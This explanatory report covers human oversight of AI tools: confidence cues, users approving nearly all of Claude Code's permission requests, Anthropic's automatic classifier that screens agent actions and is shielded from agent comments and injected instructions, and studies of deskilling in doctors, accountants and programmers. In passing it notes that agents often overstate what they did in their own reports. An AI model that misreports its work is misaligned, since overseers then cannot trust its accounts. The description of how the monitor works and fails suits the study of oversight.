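All the physicians who saw one cue also saw the other, so the trial can't show which cue worked. The accuracy figure might have made people more careful with every case, or the light might have directed their attention to the cases that needed it. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one with neither cue, one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the light and one with both. A group that saw random colours would show whether the light's information mattered or whether any warning would have had the same effect. The physicians also worked with prepared advice, in one supervised session of about 75 minutes, and could not ask ChatGPT questions.

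A red light doesn't identify the error either. These physicians could look for it because they knew medicine. A user without that knowledge might be no better off than the Estonian pupils, who usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. A more specific signal would help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people rely on it more appropriately in three fields. A pharmacist might benefit more from a note that the tool often gets children's doses wrong than from an orange light.

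### Why people approve an agent's requests

Agents act as well as write, so their users may have to judge an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

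Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on programming tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automatic check it was comparing with the testers. But lack of skill doesn't easily explain the drop in refusals, since people don't forget how to program during a session.

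The interface encourages users to approve requests without reading them. Someone who approves 200 requests this way usually suffers no harm and gets back to work sooner. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would take more than half an hour. A quarter of Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Adding more requests to make an agent safer may therefore lead users to check less.

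### Automatic checks and safer defaults

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. The agent may read files and edit those in the user's project without asking, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. Another model reviews riskier actions, such as deleting shared data or sending files elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's comments, so those comments can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain hidden instructions.

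A fast first stage blocks any action that looks suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks those it blocks. If an action still looks dangerous, the agent has to find another way. It has to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so these requests are rare enough to deserve attention.

The check blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers faced. In an earlier test, it blocked 83% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work, although there were only 52. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the old branches" may mean only the copies on her own computer. She can help by telling the agent what it must leave alone, which takes care but little technical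 knowledge.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned, so they may have done different kinds of work in the two modes. The company still recommends that people themselves review actions that make important changes to systems in use.

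An automatic check of this kind prevents damage but doesn't catch bad work. It would not block an agent that trains a model with label leakage or cites the wrong ruling, because neither action deletes or discloses anything. The user still has to review the work, and she can't review all of it in a run of several hundred steps.

Users can review an agent's plan before it starts work. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections were probably changes of preference rather than caught errors, but a plan is short, comes before the work, and uses terms users can compare with what they wanted. During the run, the agent could stop at decisions that later steps depend on, such as how to define a label. At the end, the tool could list what the agent opened, changed and tested. It should compile this list from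 its logs, since agents often overstate what they did in their own reports.

One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already divides his attention in a similar way. He leaves three or four agents running and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

### What users need to know with and without each aid

The table shows what each aid does for the user and what she still has to do herself. It draws on the results above, but no experiment has measured the skill each aid requires.

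| Aid | What the user needs without it | What she still needs with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | To know that the tool makes mistakes | To know which answers to doubt | People may stop noticing it |
| Coloured words | To suspect the right sentence | To tell a doubtful claim from an unusual choice of words | She may reject more right answers |
| Links | To find a source | To open it and judge whether it supports the claim | Time, and false confidence if she doesn't open it |
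| Explanation | To reconstruct the reasoning | To know the subject well enough to test the reasoning | Wrong answers look more convincing |
| First answer | The discipline to think before looking | Enough knowledge to produce an answer worth comparing | Time, and good advice ignored |
| Traffic light | To sense which case is doubtful | To find the error and correct it | False alarms, and silence on errors that models share |
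| Automatic check of actions | To read every command and recognise danger | To state limits clearly and judge the finished work | Some dangerous actions get through |

Most of these aids reduce the need for AI literacy more than the need for domain expertise. A new paralegal who gets a warning and a link to the ruling doesn't have to know already that AI tools misdescribe rulings, but she still has to understand the ruling. For users who can't judge the answer themselves, the most useful addition to a warning may be a button that sends the answer to someone who can.

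## Keeping the ability to check

A button that sends doubtful answers to an expert is useful only while there are still experts. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills they don't practise, and language-model tools now do much of the work on which professionals used to practise. Experienced people may lose their skills, which researchers call *deskilling*. Beginners may never acquire those skills, in which case a refresher course can't help them.

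### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use an image-recognition program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a program. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after. In the second period, the doctors were using AI for some of their other patients.

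According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that in about one patient in 17, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found before.

The doctors' skills may not have declined. The study was not randomised, and the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the fall in detection. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* gives another reason for caution. It reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with the program, also below the original 28.4%. Either the program didn't make up for the doctors' decline, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Yuichi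 Mori, one of the researchers, points out that if the decline is real, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have been performing below their usual standard without it.

A Norwegian trial that Mori also worked on found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

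| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. There was no sign that they had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the program, but the trial can't rule out a loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, and the interval for the experienced group includes a drop of about five points.

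The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid the program little attention and had little opportunity to become dependent on it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, also found no decline in performance during colonoscopies without AI, although improvement for other reasons could have hidden a loss.

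An experienced doctor is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. She may instead search less widely because she is used to a program that points things out. In a study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. If that habit carries over to colonoscopies without AI, the doctors have kept their knowledge but changed how they pay attention, and their old way of searching could return soon after they stop using the AI.

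### Accountants who forgot a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a much clearer loss of knowledge at an accounting firm in northern Europe, based on interviews. When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years, and the tax rules often require a different schedule from the one in the accounts. If the accounts write off €10,000 of the cost in the first year and the tax return deducts €25,000, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years.

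For seven years, a program did this for the firm's accountants. It also produced the tax reports and suggested answers to questions from the tax office. It was specialised accounting software, not a language model, and it rarely made mistakes. In 2015 the managers dropped it to simplify the firm's computer systems. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been recording the differences. One accountant said they hadn't known the program did this, or that it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the figures.

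The firm had taken some precautions. One accountant went to outside training and passed on what they learned, and the program could explain its calculations. But the others rarely read the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during the internal training. The accountant who had gone to the outside training left soon after the firm dropped the program. While the program worked, nobody suffered for not understanding it, so neither the staff nor their managers saw a problem.

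The accountants relearned the task by working backwards from old spreadsheets, studying the tax rules, attending compulsory training and writing manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills, and the researchers relied on interviewees' memories instead of testing them over time. Still, the interviewees' accounts agreed, and the balance sheets did contain errors. Such cases may be more common than the published evidence suggests, since firms have little reason to publicize them. Penttinen said in an interview with Aalto University that the team learned of this one from a passing remark.

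Some of the missing skill had never been learned. Two of the accountants had started in the department at about the time the program arrived. They could handle standard cases, but because the program dealt with the difficult parts, they had not learned the task as thoroughly as a veteran colleague.

### Skills that never form

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with something new. The 52 participants were programmers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could read instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without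 AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the others about 65%. The paper and the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, both give the gap as 17%, but the reported difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz comes to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code. Someone who checks AI-written code needs this skill most. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but the larger gap has a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people who had to fix these themselves learned something the quiz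 later tested.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
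| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the last three rows averaged 33%. So having the assistant did not always prevent learning. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

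The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It can't show whether the AI users would have caught up the next time they used the library, or how a year of working this way would affect a beginner. A pilot with 20 people had found an even larger gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared how successive cohorts practise a skill and found a shift that is consistent with the use of AI, but its tests don't show that AI caused it.

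Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit. Anand and Idan's students scored higher after studying with ChatGPT than without it, and Cruces and colleagues saw no sign that AI harmed understanding in their Argentine experiment. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors who had learned colonoscopy with or without AI. They report that those who had learned with AI later got better results.

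These results may differ because the students were trying to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, as an employer might. The tools also leave different amounts of work to the learner. A program that marks a polyp gives a trainee an example while she is still looking for herself, but an assistant that writes the whole solution leaves a programmer with no exercise to do.

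### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have always dropped skills when a tool made them unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears by hand. They accept that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time people could spend learning something more useful. Even the accounting firm may have benefited overall, since its program saved work for seven years and the trouble afterwards lasted about two. The firm's accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial and blames the trouble on complacency (Rinta-Kahila, 2024).

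Whether a skill is safe to drop depends on how often the tool is wrong and what else would catch its mistakes. Suppose people who stop practising catch 20% of a tool's errors instead of 80%. If the tool gets one item in 1,000 wrong, the errors left in 10,000 items rise from 2 to 8. If it gets one in 20 wrong, they rise from 100 to 400. If an automatic test also catches 90% of the errors people miss, the 100 and 400 fall to 10 and 40, so losing the skill adds 30 errors instead of 300.

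The argument for letting a skill go therefore fails when the tool makes serious mistakes and a person is the only check on them. A second language model may not help much, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. A lawyer can stop formatting her own citations, since other software can find a misplaced comma. But if she loses the ability to interpret a judgment, there may be nobody left in her office who can tell when a brief misdescribes one.

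A firm that relies on a tool also needs the tool to remain available. The accounting program was reliable, and the firm got into trouble only when it removed the program. A firm that can no longer do a task itself depends on its supplier, which can then charge more or change the product. This dependence matters less if the firm can easily hire someone with the skill, but hiring becomes harder when most firms in the field have stopped practising it.

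People can often drop part of a skill. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. They kept questions about reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts because people need these abilities to supervise the tool. On this view, a programmer can safely forget the exact form of a command as long as she still understands what it does. It isn't certain that people can keep that understanding for long without writing code themselves, and a quiz taken after an hour can't settle that.

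### Practice for experienced people

The simplest remedy is to do some of the work without AI, which needn't take much extra time. If a tool cuts the time for a memo from four hours to two, a lawyer who writes one memo in ten without it still saves 18 of the 20 hours she would save by using it for all ten.

The accountants' recovery suggests that doing the work again can restore a lost skill, though they also had training and strong pressure to improve. Whether occasional practice prevents the loss is less clear. In the three months after AI arrived, the Polish doctors did about 34 colonoscopies each without it, yet their detection rate still appeared to fall. Practice may work better with feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, but a lawyer can compare her own memo with the tool's version and check each difference. How often people need to practise remains unknown.

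An employer would also have to make sure the practice happens. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. These were paid online participants with little at stake, but an employee with a deadline also has a reason to cheat. While the accounting firm was using the program, it encouraged most of its staff to attend outside training, but it made training compulsory only after the errors came to light.

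Offices could also borrow a practice from aviation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research that links plane crashes to pilots who had come to rely on automation and couldn't respond properly when it failed. Airlines have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators because real ones are too rare to provide practice. An office could switch off the tool for an afternoon and give the team an awkward question of the kind a client or the tax office might ask. This exercise would probably have shown the accounting firm within an hour that nobody could explain its figures.

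The best evidence for such rehearsals comes from Bahner and colleagues' study of a simulated plant, where practice helped only with the kind of failure people had already experienced. An office would therefore have to rehearse wrong and incomplete answers as well as outages. Scenario training for work with language models remains a promising proposal.

### Work reserved for beginners

Junior lawyers, programmers and accountants have traditionally learned by doing simple work that a senior colleague then corrects. Language-model tools do much of this work well and often help beginners most, so managers have a strong reason to give the work to a tool or have juniors use one to do it. A firm that keeps some of the work for juniors to do by hand pays for their slower work now. The benefit comes years later, when those juniors can check other people's drafts, and by then they may work for a competitor.

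Reserving work for juniors is also still a proposal, but Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives it some support, because the group without AI learned more and took hardly any longer. The time difference may be larger on real tasks. The experiment also suggests a quicker version, in which juniors may ask the AI about concepts but have to write the work and fix the errors themselves. The seven programmers who chose to work this way took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. Some products now have a learning mode meant to encourage this, but the experiment didn't test any of them. To find out whether the approach works, researchers would have to assign it at random and test people months later.

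Only some routine tasks are worth keeping. A junior lawyer learns little from renumbering paragraphs, but summarising a judgment teaches her to find what the court decided, a skill she will need to check a tool's summary. She could write her own summary first, then compare it with the tool's and explain the differences to a senior colleague. This takes more of the senior colleague's time than reviewing a finished draft, which is another reason firms may not do it.

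### Testing the ability to find errors

People don't reliably notice that they are losing a skill. The accountants weren't worried while the program worked. Beginners may have a better idea of what they haven't learned. The programmers who used AI rated their learning lower than those who didn't, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But neither group could have said how many errors they would miss.

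A firm that measures catch rates with planted errors can repeat the test every six months, using new errors of similar difficulty. Suppose ten people each check work with 20 planted errors. If the team's catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, the drop is probably not due to chance. For one person, the same drop means catching 14 errors instead of 16, which could easily be chance. The test is therefore better for deciding whether a team needs more practice than for judging individuals.

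Repeated testing is also a proposal, and there is no direct evidence that it preserves skill. It can reveal a loss of skill, as the record of detection rates may have done in Poland, but someone then has to provide the practice. People also check more carefully when they know they are being tested, so a test measures what they can find, which may be more than they find in ordinary work. Mixing planted errors into normal work would give a more realistic figure, but someone would have to reliably remove them before the work goes out.

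Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for earlier warning signs, such as whether people know what the tool is doing, keep up with the rules of their field and examine the results. Some of this can come out in conversation, as when the head of the accounting centre asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from and was told only that they came from the program's report.
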